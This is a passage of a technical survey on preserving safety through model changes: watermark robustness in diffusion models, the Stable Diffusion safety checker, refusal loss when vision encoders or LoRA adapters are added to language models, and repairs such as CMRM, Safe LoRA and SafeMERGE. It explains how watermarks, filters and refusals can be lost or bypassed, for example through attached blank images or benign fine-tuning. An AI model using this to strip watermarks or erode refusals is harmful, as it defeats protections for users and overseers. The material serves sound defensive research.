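| Location of the mark | New backbone, same decoder | New decoder, same backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder weights (Stable Signature) | Survives | Lost |
| Modules in the decoder (LaWa) | Survives | Lost until the owner trains new modules |
| Finished latent (MarkPlugger) | Survived on two later versions | Uncertain, even if the decoder accepts the same latents |
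| Starting noise (Tree-Ring) | Survives, but detection needs the new backbone | Should survive |

The entries for marks in the latent or the noise assume that the operator's software still adds the mark. A standard pipeline doesn't add it, so moving the model files to one would remove either mark, even though no component had changed.

### Binding the decoder to marked noise

A provider who distributes a model can't control which software its users run. *Secure and Efficient Watermarking for Latent Diffusion Models in Model Distribution Scenarios* (Lei, Gai and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes DistriMark, which makes the decoder work properly only if generation began with marked noise.

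A small network turns the user's message into a probability distribution close to that of ordinary noise, and the generator draws its starting noise from this distribution. The backbone denoises it as usual. The decoder receives the finished latent z and, through extra connections into its middle layers, the starting noise as well. Fine-tuning teaches the decoder to treat marked and unmarked noise differently. For marked noise, the main loss is

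L_marked = LPIPS(D_o(z), D_v(z)) + ‖D_o(z) − D_v(z)‖²

where D_o is the original decoder, D_v is the new one and LPIPS measures visible difference. This keeps the picture close to normal. For unmarked noise, the loss is

L_unmarked = ‖D_o(z_r) − D_v(z)‖² − λ‖D_o(z) − D_v(z)‖²

The first term pulls the output towards the image the original decoder produces from random noise z_r, and the second pushes it away from the correct image.

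Lei and colleagues tested DistriMark on Stable Diffusion 2. They recovered 98.3% of the watermark bits from unmodified pictures and 93.9% after common edits, compared with 98.9% and 81.2% for Stable Signature. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, they detected the watermark in every unmodified picture and in 98.9% of the edited ones.

Picture quality was measured by PSNR, which compares a picture pixel by pixel with the original decoder's version; higher is better. Pictures from marked noise scored 30.8 decibels, a typical pixel error of about 3% of the brightness range. Pictures from unmarked noise scored 14.7 decibels, or about 18%, which is severe damage but not necessarily pure noise. Without the extra connections, the scores were 31.7 and 30.3, so the decoder reproduced both almost equally well. Strengthening the connections lowered the score for unmarked noise slightly, to 12.1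 decibels, but also lowered the score for marked noise to 26.3.

Because of the binding, a user who moves the supplied decoder to a standard pipeline gets damaged pictures and knows that something is wrong. With Stable Signature, nobody would notice a missing mark without testing for it.

But the binding works only if users keep the supplied decoder. The backbone is unchanged, so the stock decoder should turn its latents into normal pictures whether or not the noise was marked. Lei and colleagues do not report testing this swap. The message could survive the swap because it is in the noise, not the decoder's weights, but the software would no longer need to add it to produce normal pictures.

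Swapping the backbone causes a separate problem because reading the message involves running the denoising process backwards. The provider would need the old backbone to read messages in old pictures and the new one to read messages in new pictures. Changing the number of denoising steps matters less. Lei and colleagues found that accuracy stayed about the same when generation and detection used different numbers of steps.

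### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

The safety checker in early Stable Diffusion releases examines the finished picture. Its developers didn't document how it works, so *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022) reconstructs the process from the public code. CLIP's image encoder turns the picture into an embedding e. The checker compares e with 17 stored embeddings, which its developers computed from short descriptions of unsafe content. This works because CLIP gives a picture and a matching caption similar embeddings. The checker blocks the picture if, for any stored concept cᵢ,

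cos(e, cᵢ) > τᵢ − a

Each concept has its own threshold τᵢ. The adjustment a is normally zero, but it rises if the picture resembles one of three other "special care" concepts. Suppose a picture's similarity to a concept is 0.195 and that concept's threshold is 0.20. The picture would normally pass, but an adjustment of 0.01 would lower the threshold to 0.19 and block it. According to a comment in Hugging Face's copy of the code, a larger adjustment also blocks more harmless images.

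The safety checker doesn't use the backbone's weights. A reply in the Hugging Face forum thread *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?* reports that the checker worked on a model customised with DreamBooth. But the checker depends on its own CLIP encoder, because its stored embeddings and thresholds would mean little in another encoder's space.

The checker is nevertheless easy to lose in an upgrade. Diffusers is Hugging Face's software library for image generators, and the *Text-to-image* page of its version 0.38 documentation still lists the checker as a separate component. An operator can replace the checker or switch it off, which makes the library print a warning.

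Later pipelines may not include a safety checker. Stable Diffusion 2.1 came configured without one, and according to a reply in the forum thread *SDXL Safety Checker*, the pipeline for Stable Diffusion XL doesn't include the earlier checker either. An owner who upgrades from version 1.5 can therefore lose the filter without choosing to. The version 1.5 pipeline returns a true-or-false flag for each picture when a checker is loaded. If there is no checker, the flag field contains "None", so an application that blocks only pictures marked "true" would let everything through. For version 2.1, the owner can load the old checker manually.

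A hosting company can keep a filter in place through such changes by running the filter on its own servers. Replicate, which hosts models for other developers, turns on a safety checker for its web interface, according to Replicate's *Safety checking*. The checker covers Stable Diffusion XL, FLUX and all fine-tuned versions of either, so a customer's new adapter doesn't remove it.

The checker may be inaccurate on a new backbone even if it runs, because its stored concepts and thresholds stay fixed while the pictures change. It already made odd mistakes on Stable Diffusion. *Attention Shift* (2024) lists harmless prompts whose pictures the checker blacked out, including "An image of a triangle" and a description of a blue cow beside a tree. These are individual examples and don't give an error rate. After the DICE erasure on a newer backbone, SD3.5 Turbo, the checker flagged far more of Ziv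 and Sharif's pictures than NudeNet did. An owner who installs the old checker on a new generator would need people to label a sample of its pictures to find out which filter is more accurate.

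## Connecting a vision encoder to an aligned language model

The Stable Diffusion safety checker may become less accurate on pictures unlike those its developers had in mind. A language model's safety training has a similar weakness. The training taught the model to refuse harmful requests in text, and a vision encoder adds a kind of input that this training did not cover. A model that refuses a written request may therefore answer it when the user attaches a picture, even a blank one.

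Adding vision can weaken a language model's refusals in two ways. A picture can move the model's internal state away from the states that trigger a refusal, even if no weights change. Developers also usually train the language model further to use pictures well, and this can damage the weights behind its refusals. Testing the same model with and without a picture shows the effect of the new input, while testing the language model on text alone before and after vision training shows the damage to its weights.

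### From the picture to the refusal

In LLaVA-1.5, an open model that many studies use, the projector passes each picture to the language model as 576 vectors, each the same length as a word vector.

Word vectors come from a fixed table with one entry for each token in the vocabulary, so safety training on text covers only sequences of those entries. Image vectors can lie anywhere. Developers usually train the projector first, on pictures with captions, while the encoder and the language model stay frozen. The loss is

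L_pre = −log P(caption | f_W(H))

where H stands for the encoder's features and f_W for the projector. The loss is low when the language model produces the right caption, and nothing in it requires the image vectors to resemble word vectors. Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, found that image vectors in a LLaVA model were more than 30 times as far from text vectors as text vectors were from each other.

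The language model's response depends heavily on its internal state at the last token of the input, which gathers information from everything before it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMAligner*, describe refusal with a single direction in this state. The direction d points from the average state for harmless text requests to the average state for harmful ones that the model refuses. An input x with state e(x) then has the score

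s(x) = (e(x) − μ) · d

where μ is the average state for harmless inputs. The model tends to refuse if the score exceeds a threshold τ. To estimate τ, they pushed the states of 20 harmless inputs along d until the model refused, and took the median push. They did this separately for text and for pictures.

They then gave each model 972 requests in two forms, as text alone and as a picture with text. Two of the tested models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, each judged that both forms had the same intent in at least 97% of the unsafe cases.

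| Model | Refusals, text only | Refusals, with picture | Past the threshold, text only | Past the threshold, with picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41.6% | 0.6% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.4% | 4.0% | 31.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.0% | 49.8% | 91.6% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 76.2% | 49.3% | 89.0% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.0% | 57.0% | – | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 69.0% | 46.9% | – | – |

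Every model's refusal rate drops by 22 to 41 percentage points when the request includes a picture. The four open models also reach the threshold much less often, which fits the explanation.

The refusal mechanism that the models learned from text still works when a picture is present, but many harmful picture inputs don't activate it. When Zhang and colleagues pushed the states of harmless picture inputs along d by the amount τ, the models refused 68% to 92% of them. When they pushed the states by the same amount at right angles to d, the models refused at most 18%.

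*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for requests to locate something in a picture. On a scale where typical harmless text scores 0 and harmful text scores 1, harmful requests of this kind scored only 0.08 in VisionReasoner-7B and 0.23 in Qwen3-VL-8B.

### Measuring the shift and reversing it

*Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of the picture by giving three models the same harmful requests in five forms. Each model combines CLIP with the language model Vicuna. The requests came from VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful questions paired with harmless pictures that aren't needed to answer them. The table gives the share of responses that another language model judged unsafe.

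| Input | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | ShareGPT4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.9% | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Request and a written caption | 5.5% | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Request and the original picture | 61.5% | 31.8% | 57.1% |
| Request and the picture with added noise | 57.2% | 32.9% | 55.3% |
| Request and a blank picture | 56.9% | 38.5% | 52.4% |

Each column describes one set of weights, so weight damage cannot explain the differences within a column. The content of the pictures cannot explain them either, because a blank picture does about as much harm as the original and a caption does very little. The presence of image vectors seems to be enough to cause the harm. When Liu and colleagues plotted the final layer's states in two dimensions, inputs with and without pictures formed clearly separate clusters.

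Their repair, CMRM (Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation), moves the state back while the model is running:

h* = h_o + α(h_t − h_c)

Here h_o is the state for the request with its real picture, h_t is the state for the request alone, and h_c is the state for the request with a meaningless picture. The difference h_t − h_c estimates the effect of having any picture. Adding it to h_o should remove that effect and keep the information from the real picture. The method corrects the last token's state in every layer, usually with α = 1. At α = 2, the states overshoot the text cluster and the answers get worse.

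One version computes the difference separately for each request. It lowered the unsafe rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLSafe from 61.5% to 3.2%, close to the rate for text. Another version uses one direction for all requests, which takes considerably less computation, and lowered the rate to 5.4%. Accuracy on the ScienceQA test fell by about two percentage points with either version.

CMRM reduced unsafe responses much less in a later comparison by Yang and colleagues. Across seven test settings, it lowered the average unsafe rate of a LoRA-trained LLaVA-1.5-7B from 50.4% to 45.2%. On one test with the harmful content inside the picture, the rate rose from 59.0% to 62.8%. The comparison also used a different model version and judge, but it makes sense that CMRM would help less on this test, because it restores the model's response to harmful text and much of the harm here is in the picture.

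Zhang and colleagues' method, MMAligner, corrects the shift through training instead. It moves the states of harmful image inputs past the refusal threshold and keeps those of harmless inputs close to their original positions. The average refusal rate for harmful image inputs rose to 99% on the four open models, and general performance fell by less than 2%.

### Damage to the language model's own weights

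A text-only test can show whether vision training has damaged the language model itself. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) ran such a test on LLaMA-2 Chat 7B in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* They followed LLaVA's recipe, which trains the projector first and then the projector and the language model together. They removed every training example that a text or image classifier marked as unsafe.

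The attack success rate on text-only tests still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. These tests don't use the new input path, so it cannot be the cause. Most of this average comes from WildJailbreak, a large set of adversarial prompts. On SorryBench, a smaller set, the rate rose from 6.5% to 26.2%. With pictures, the trained model's attack success rate was 96.2%.

The language model's other abilities were intact, with an average score of 51.4% both before and after vision training on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and languages. But the model now refused requests of all kinds less often. Its refusal rate on XSTest's harmless questions, which are worded to sound dangerous, fell from 68% to 19.6%, so some of the lost refusals were ones users wouldn't have wanted.

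Earlier research had linked refusal to layers 6 to 14 of this model. In a separate comparison, Lee and colleagues froze these layers during vision training. The text-only attack success rate was 41.3%, compared with 58.6% when they trained all layers. With pictures, freezing the layers lowered the rate only from 97.3% to 91.5%. Freezing preserved some of the safety on text but did little for pictures, as one would expect if the new input path causes separate damage.

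Xu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, found almost no loss of safety on text, although Lee and colleagues call the loss "inevitable". They collected 20,531 pictures of subjects such as guns, knives and alcohol, captioned them with a vision-language model, and asked models to describe the harmful content. Given captions about guns, the language model Qwen-7B-Chat avoided a harmful response 86.4% of the time. Its vision version, Qwen-VL-Chat, did so 86.9% of the time for captions but only 5.7% for the pictures. Two other pairs of models showed the same pattern.

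The studies probably disagree in large part because they used different tests. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered only 1.9% of VLSafe's plainly harmful requests without a picture, but its text-only attack success rate was 58.7% in the tests by Lee and colleagues. A vision-trained model can evidently keep refusing obviously harmful requests and still become much weaker against harder ones. An owner who tests only the obvious requests would miss this damage.

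Ordinary safety training after the vision training repaired most of the harm. With safety examples that included pictures, the attack success rate fell to 0.7% on both text and pictures, but the model refused 73.2% of the harmless XSTest questions, and its average accuracy on picture tasks fell from 64% to about 42%. Mixing the safety examples into the vision training instead preserved accuracy, but the text-only attack success rate stayed at 44.8%.

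Lee and colleagues therefore merged the weights of two models:

θ = 0.4 θ_safe + 0.6 θ_chat

The first is the model with the extra safety training, and the second had extra training on conversations about pictures. The merged model had attack success rates of 0.3% on text and 0.7% on pictures, and its average accuracy on picture tasks was 61.6%. It kept the safety of the first model and recovered most of the lost accuracy. The repair worked less well when they started from Vicuna. That merged model was just as safe, but its accuracy on picture tasks was 49.4%, compared with 61.1% for the model without safety training.

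The merge doesn't simply restore the original language model's safety, because one of the two merged models had learned from unsafe pictures. This repair therefore requires safety examples with pictures.

### Aligning pictures with text during training

Developers can also try to prevent the shift when they connect the two components. To find the layers where refusal begins, Xu and colleagues looked for where the probability of words such as "sorry" rises most. In these layers, a picture's states were not very similar to those of a caption with the same meaning. Adding the caption's average state to the picture's states made models refuse harmful pictures more often, especially when the researchers added it in these layers.

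Their training method, Text-Guided Alignment (TGA), therefore compares internal states and not just the final answer. For each training picture, one model writes a caption and a search system retrieves a related text. The method adds this term to the usual loss:

L_guide = Σ_j { −cos(I_j, C_j) + log[1 + exp(cos(R_j, C_j) − cos(I_j, C_j))] }

I_j, C_j and R_j are the average states in layer j for the picture, its caption and the retrieved text. The first part pulls I_j towards C_j. The second part is small when I_j is closer to C_j than R_j is, which discourages the model from copying the retrieved text.

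Xu and colleagues trained a TGA model with CLIP and the language model Mistral-7B. Averaged over seven subjects, it avoided a harmful response for 21% of the pictures, compared with 1% for LLaVA-1.6 with the same language model. Mistral avoided one for 34% when it received captions instead of pictures, so TGA preserved a little more than 60% of Mistral's safety, which was itself fairly low. On general picture tasks, TGA scored about the same as a comparable LLaVA model or slightly better.

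The method used no safety training on pictures, but the retrieval collection included 5,000 texts on harmful subjects. The test also counts a model's refusal to describe a bottle of alcohol or a knife as a success. Many users would see that as a fault, so a higher score isn't always an improvement.

Yang and colleagues act earlier, when only the projector is in training. Their method, ReGap, adds the average squared distance between every image vector f_a and every text vector g_b for the same example:

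L = L_pre + α · (1/mn) Σ_a Σ_b ‖f_a − g_b‖²

There are m image vectors and n text vectors. A short warm-up sets α so that both parts of the loss have a similar size. The method needs no safety data and adds about 5% to the training time.

| Test setting | Vicuna, text only | LLaVA-1.5-7B | With ReGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request with a matching web picture | 26.1% | 68.3% | 52.0% |
| Harmful content inside the picture | 0.5% | 59.0% | 58.8% |
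| Average of all seven settings | 12.4% | 50.4% | 44.8% |

ReGap closes only about a seventh of the average gap between the vision model and its language model. It helps most when the harm is in the written request and has almost no effect when the harm is in the picture. It helped two other models more, lowering the average unsafe rate from 39.5% to 30.6% on ShareGPT4V and from 54.4% to 30.1% on MiniGPT-4, although the MiniGPT-4 figure covers only three settings. LLaVA's average score on general tasks fell slightly, from 49.6 to 48.5.

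Yang and colleagues also report that models with a larger gap between image and text vectors tend to be less safe, with a correlation of 0.71 across what they describe as five models. With so few models, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance. The ReGap experiments are better evidence because they change the gap and measure the effect on the same kind of model.

### Tests that repeat the harm in the text

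A model can pass many picture safety tests without using the picture. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *VLSBench* that the written question often repeats the harmful content. They used a safety classifier to judge test examples with and without their pictures. Given both picture and text, it marked 91.35% of the examples in the VLSafe test as unsafe. For 91.08% of the examples, it also marked the text alone as unsafe. Three other tests gave similar results, with differences of less than one percentage point.

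A high score on such a test therefore can't show that safety has carried over to pictures. Liu and colleagues' finding about the shift still holds. In VLSafe the text alone is enough reason to refuse, so the sharp rise in unsafe answers shows that an irrelevant picture disrupts refusal. Their repair, CMRM, restored refusals of harmful text, but that is little evidence of whether the model can recognise harm in a picture.

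Each of the 2,241 examples in VLSBench pairs a picture with a harmless question, and the two are unsafe only in combination. A question about how much to use for fast results, for example, becomes unsafe beside a picture of drugs and syringes. Hu and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5-7B different kinds of safety training and compared the results. An answer counts as safe if it is a refusal or includes a warning.

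| Safety training | Safe answers, VLSafe | Safe answers, VLSBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 6.6% |
| Text examples only | 99.6% | 14.0% |
| Preference training with pictures (PPO) | 99.7% | 35.5% |

Training on text looks as good as training with pictures on VLSafe, but VLSBench shows a large difference between the two and shows that neither is sufficient for this model.

The result for Qwen2-VL-7B is more hopeful for safety learned from text. Training it on text examples alone raised its share of safe answers on VLSBench from 13.8% to 67.4%, compared with 78.4% for training with pictures. Either text training carried over well to this model, or it made the model more cautious about everything. VLSBench can't show which, because all its pairs are unsafe.

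Testing a model on safe and unsafe versions of the same picture can show whether it recognizes the hazard or is just generally cautious. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) built 60 such pairs that differ only in a small region. In one pair, the user asks about crossing, and the traffic light is red in only one version. They asked three newer models whether each combination of picture and question was safe, and separately whether they could see the changed detail.

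In 61 of the 78 cases where the models judged an unsafe picture as safe, they correctly identified the hazardous detail. The encoder and projector had therefore passed on enough information to see the hazard, but the language model failed to use it in its safety judgement. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues followed the internal states and traced the loss to the step where information moves from the image tokens to the text after them. Strengthening the attention to selected image tokens at this step corrected 32 of 59 missed hazards. An encoder with sharper vision would probably not fix this kind of failure on its own.

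### Exchanging one vision encoder for another

All these results concern adding vision to a language model or changing how the two connect. An owner may also want to replace an existing encoder, such as swapping CLIP for the newer SigLIP 2. A short literature search found no test that measured safety before and after an ordinary swap like this.

*A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares many encoders with the same language models. With one language model, the best version of SigLIP 2 averaged 55.0 and a standard CLIP averaged 49.8. But the eleven scores in each average measure abilities such as reading charts and describing pictures, not safety.

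The encoder swaps that have safety results use encoders designed for safety or robustness. Yang and colleagues tested LLaVA with SimCLIP and RobustCLIP, two versions of CLIP trained to resist manipulated images, and the average unsafe rate fell from 50.4% to about 44%. Combining either encoder with ReGap lowered it to about 34%. *SafeR-CLIP* (2025) reports that a safety-trained SigLIP encoder cut LLaVA-OneVision's unsafe outputs from 19.6% to 9.4%, with an average loss of 3.6% on three general tests. *Safe-CLIP* (2023) had earlier found that LLaVA produced less inappropriate text with a similarly trained CLIP. These results show that the encoder can considerably affect safety, but not what effect an encoder chosen for accuracy would have.

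An ordinary encoder swap could make the system safer or less safe. A new encoder usually needs a new projector, and ReGap shows that changing how the projector is trained can change the unsafe rate, even with the same encoder and original language model. If the developer also retrains the language model, this may further damage its weights.

*Deep Pre-Alignment for VLMs* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) goes further, replacing the usual encoder with a small vision-language model whose language layers bring the image features closer to text before the main language model receives them. This narrowed the gap between image and text representations and reduced the damage to the main model's text abilities. On MATH-500, a mathematics test, the language model Qwen3-4B scored 84.8% before vision training, 36.4% after training with an ordinary encoder and 54.2% after training with the new design.

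Both changes might help preserve refusals, since a wide gap and altered weights are the suspected causes of the loss. But Yu and colleagues list eight benchmarks with pictures and three with text, and none of them measures safety.

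## LoRA adapters and portable safety modules for language models

Training a language model to process images can weaken its refusals, and so can adding a small adapter trained on harmless text. A LoRA update BA can offset safety training stored in the backbone, just as it can offset concept erasure in an image generator. Unloading the adapter restores the old behaviour but also removes the skill it added, so researchers have looked for ways to correct the adapter or to add a second one that brings refusals back.

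### How a harmless adapter weakens refusal

Developers usually train an adapter on pairs of requests and answers. For a request x whose answer consists of the tokens y₁ to y_T, the loss is

L(A, B) = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The loss is low when the model gives the example answer a high probability. If every example pairs a harmless request with a helpful answer, the loss does not reward the model for refusing harmful requests. Training may then make the model more likely to start answering requests in general, including ones it used to refuse.

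The largest measurement of this effect comes from *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). They trained 120 adapters, three for each combination of eight chat models and five public datasets. The three adapters differed only in the random seed, and each was trained on 1,600 examples. Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca contain varied instructions, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MedQA contains medical exam questions.

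They then gave each model 288 harmful requests and counted an adapter as weakening refusal if it raised the attack success rate by at least 10 percentage points. The table shows the attack success rates, with the number of adapters in brackets.

| Model | No adapter | Adapters that weakened refusal | Other adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% (9) | 0.3–1.4% (6) |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% (9) | 1.4–3.8% (6) |
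| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% (9) | 21.9–28.1% (6) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 18.1–23.6% (4) | 1.7–15.3% (11) |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 11.8–47.6% (10) | 0.3–8.3% (5) |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 13.2–35.8% (7) | 0.7–11.1% (8) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 11.1–21.9% (9) | 0.3–2.8% (6) |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% (9) | 0.3–1.0% (6) |

Within a margin of 10 points, 54 of the 120 adapters preserved refusal. Nearly all the weakening came from training on varied instructions. The narrow tasks weakened refusal in only one model, OLMo-2-13B, where training on GSM8K raised the attack success rate by 23 to 35 points. Training all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on the instruction datasets weakened refusal more than LoRA did, with attack success rates of 41% to 84%.

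The random seed also mattered. Adapters for the same model and dataset typically differed by 5 points and sometimes by as much as 26, so testing one adapter doesn't establish the safety of another trained with a different seed.

Cao and colleagues also looked for where refusal breaks down. They fitted a linear classifier on each original model's internal state to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. The classifier still separated the two almost perfectly at the last token of the request, even in models that answered most harmful requests.

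Chat software adds a few tokens after the request to mark the start of the assistant's turn, and the model computes the first word of its answer at the last of these tokens. At this token, models with weakened refusal kept a median of 38% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 87% for the other models. On a scale where harmless requests average 0 and harmful ones originally averaged 1, the harmful requests that models still refused scored about 0.62 and those they answered scored about 0.39.

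So the fine-tuned models still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but the difference has less influence on how the answer begins. Cao and colleagues leave open whether the shift causes the weaker refusal or only accompanies it. If it is the cause, a repair wouldn't need to reteach the model which requests are harmful.

After 25 of the 200 training steps, or about 200 examples, runs that ended with weakened refusal had already lost half the separation at this token.

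Other tests found much smaller effects, or the opposite effect. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on a cleaned version of Alpaca. A judge model scored its responses to harmful requests from AdvBench on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5. The average was 1.13, so at most 13% of responses scored above 1. With Alpaca adapters from Cao and colleagues, the same model answered at least 34% of harmful requests, many of them also from AdvBench. The cleaned data and different training settings may explain the gap. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a benign adapter raised the refusal rate of a small Llama model from 82% to 95%. Knowing that the training data is harmless is therefore little help in predicting how an adapter will affect refusal.

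### The audit of public adapters

Owners who download an adapter often can't inspect its training data, and the adapter's description may be wrong. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) checked public adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct before merging them. Some belonged to a different version of the base model, without any warning. Others had weight changes so close to zero that they did almost nothing. Two of the four candidates for Mistral failed the audit.

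Both faults distort tests of merging, which measure interference, or how much the merged adapters damage abilities the model already had. An adapter made for an older version of the model may still load, but its corrections were meant for weights that have since changed. The damage would occur even if the owner loaded this adapter alone, but the test counts it as an effect of merging.

An adapter with almost no effect causes a different error. If a tester averages four adapters and two of them are inert, each working adapter has a quarter of its normal strength, rather than the half it would have if the tester averaged only the two that work. The tester then reports a result for a four-way merge but has measured only two weakened adapters.

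Including the faulty adapters raised the measured interference by about 10 percentage points, but interference was still considerable without them. When Aharon and colleagues simply merged four adapters that had passed, Llama's score fell by 10.5 points on GSM8K and by 18.3 points on HumanEval, a programming test. The merged adapters caused no measurable loss at half strength.

The audit measured abilities, not refusal, but the same faults would distort safety tests. An inert adapter leaves the model unchanged, so it passes any refusal test the base model passes, and a collection with many such adapters would make public adapters look safer than they are. With a mismatched adapter, a tester couldn't tell whether the training data or the wrong base model had weakened refusal. The owner can check for both faults with little computation by comparing the declared base model with the one in use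 and computing the norm of BA.

### The Safe LoRA rule

One way to repair a finished adapter is to remove the part of its update that doesn't fit with the model's safety training. Hsu, Lin and Yu (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, do this without any data or further training. They use the fact that developers often publish both a base model, which only continues text, and a chat version that follows instructions and refuses some requests. For each layer they take the difference

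V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

V contains everything that turned the base model into a chat model, so it covers the ability to follow instructions as well as refusals. The method multiplies the adapter's update ΔW = BA by

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

where ‖V‖ is the norm of V. It then measures the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, CΔW replaces ΔW in that layer. Otherwise the update stays as it is.

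Here is an invented example of the rule with two numbers per layer. Suppose the step from the base model to the chat model is the column vector V = (1, 0). VVᵀ is then a two-by-two matrix with a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and ‖V‖ is 1, so multiplying by C keeps an update's first number and sets the second to zero. The threshold in this example is 0.7.

- The update (4, 3) becomes (4, 0). The cosine similarity between the two is 4/5 = 0.8, so the layer keeps (4, 3).
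- The update (3, 4) becomes (3, 0). The similarity is 3/5 = 0.6, so (3, 0) replaces the original update.

The second layer loses its larger number, which may have contributed to the adapter's skill, so the method changes only some layers. *Safe LoRA* reports a good balance between safety and skill from changing about 11% of the layers in Llama-2-7B-Chat and up to 35% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

The rule checks whether an update lies along V but not which way it points, so it can pass an update that would undo the alignment. In the example, the update (−4, 0) points directly away from the chat model, but multiplying by C leaves it unchanged, so its similarity is 1 and it passes.

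The length of V matters too. If V is (0.5, 0), C multiplies the first number by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, and (3, 4) becomes (1.5, 0). C is therefore a true projection only in special cases, and it can shrink an update as well as change its direction. Hsu and colleagues treat C as a fast substitute for the exact projection V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, which takes about 250 times as long to compute. But when V is square, the exact formula works only if V is invertible, and the result is then the identity matrix, which leaves the update unchanged, whereas C can still change the update because it rescales.

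Some of Safe LoRA's benefit may thus come from weakening the adapter. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) supports this view. In its tests of defences against harmful fine-tuning, shrinking the update to the same size repaired refusal as well as a projection like Safe LoRA's did. An owner who tries Safe LoRA should compare it with the same adapter at reduced strength.

Safe LoRA helps preserve refusals when the training data is harmless. In *Turning the Spell Around*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter for Llama-2-7B-Chat on the Dolly dataset. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 99.8% to 82.7% without Safe LoRA, but only to 95.5% with it.

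### Merging in safety with SafeMERGE and LSSF

Another option is to combine the weights of a safe model with those of the customised one. A plain average of whole models can dilute safety. Let W_u be a base model's weights, let W_u + V be its chat version, and let W_u + D be a version that someone fine-tuned for another purpose. Their average is

W_u + V/2 + D/2

The merge keeps only half of the alignment step V, even if D is harmless. Refusal rates may not fall by half, because behaviour doesn't change in proportion to the weights, but the merge does nothing specific to preserve V. In earlier work that Abu Shairah and colleagues cite, Hammoud and colleagues found that including an unsafe model makes the merged model less safe unless the merging method explicitly includes alignment.

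Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, avoid a general average by merging only the layers that fail Safe LoRA's similarity test. They first train a second adapter on up to 2,500 harmful requests with safe answers. In each failing layer, the new update is

ΔW_merged = αΔW_task + (1 − α)ΔW_safe

With α = 0.7, for instance, the layer combines 70% of the task update with 30% of the safe one. The owner trains the safe adapter once per backbone and can reuse it for other tasks.

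Djuhera and colleagues trained four chat models on GSM8K and compared the two repairs. The table gives the share of unsafe responses on DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests.

| Model | Original | After GSM8K | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 5.0% | 27.8% | 10.2% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3% | 28.3% | 15.1% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 25.3% | 22.3% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.2% | 22.1% | 19.4% | 10.1% |

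Safe LoRA reverses about three quarters of the damage on the two Llama models but less than half on the two Qwen models. SafeMERGE does better on all four, and three of them end up safer than they were originally. The rule for choosing layers can't explain why a model would end up safer than it started, so part of the gain must come from the extra safety training. Neither repair lowers GSM8K accuracy by more than about one percentage point.

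Training on GSM8K clearly weakened Llama-3.1-8B's safety here, although Cao and colleagues found that GSM8K adapters left the same model's refusals intact. The two teams used different test requests and training settings, so an owner can't assume an adapter is safe because its training dataset has a reputation for being safe.

Mixing safety examples into the task's training data is simpler and often works well. It lowered the unsafe rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning on GSM8K to 7.5%, the same as SafeMERGE. But it has to be done during training, so it doesn't help someone who has downloaded a finished adapter.

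*LSSF* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) filters a safety vector before adding it to the fine-tuned model. The vector is the difference between the aligned model and a copy that no longer refuses harmful requests. An earlier method, RESTA, adds such a vector unfiltered, and the model can lose much of the skill it gained from fine-tuning. In one of the *LSSF* paper's tests, RESTA reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at sorting questions by topic from 63% to 25%.

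To filter the vector, Zhou and colleagues run 128 harmful requests with safe refusals through the aligned model. At each layer they find the main directions of the outputs with singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by how much of the variation they account for. A measure based on entropy determines how many directions to keep in each layer. With these directions as the columns of a matrix U, the repaired weights are roughly

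θ′ = θ_task + αUUᵀδ

UUᵀ keeps the part of δ that lies along the main directions and discards the rest, and α sets the strength. (The full method also gives the strongest directions extra weight.)

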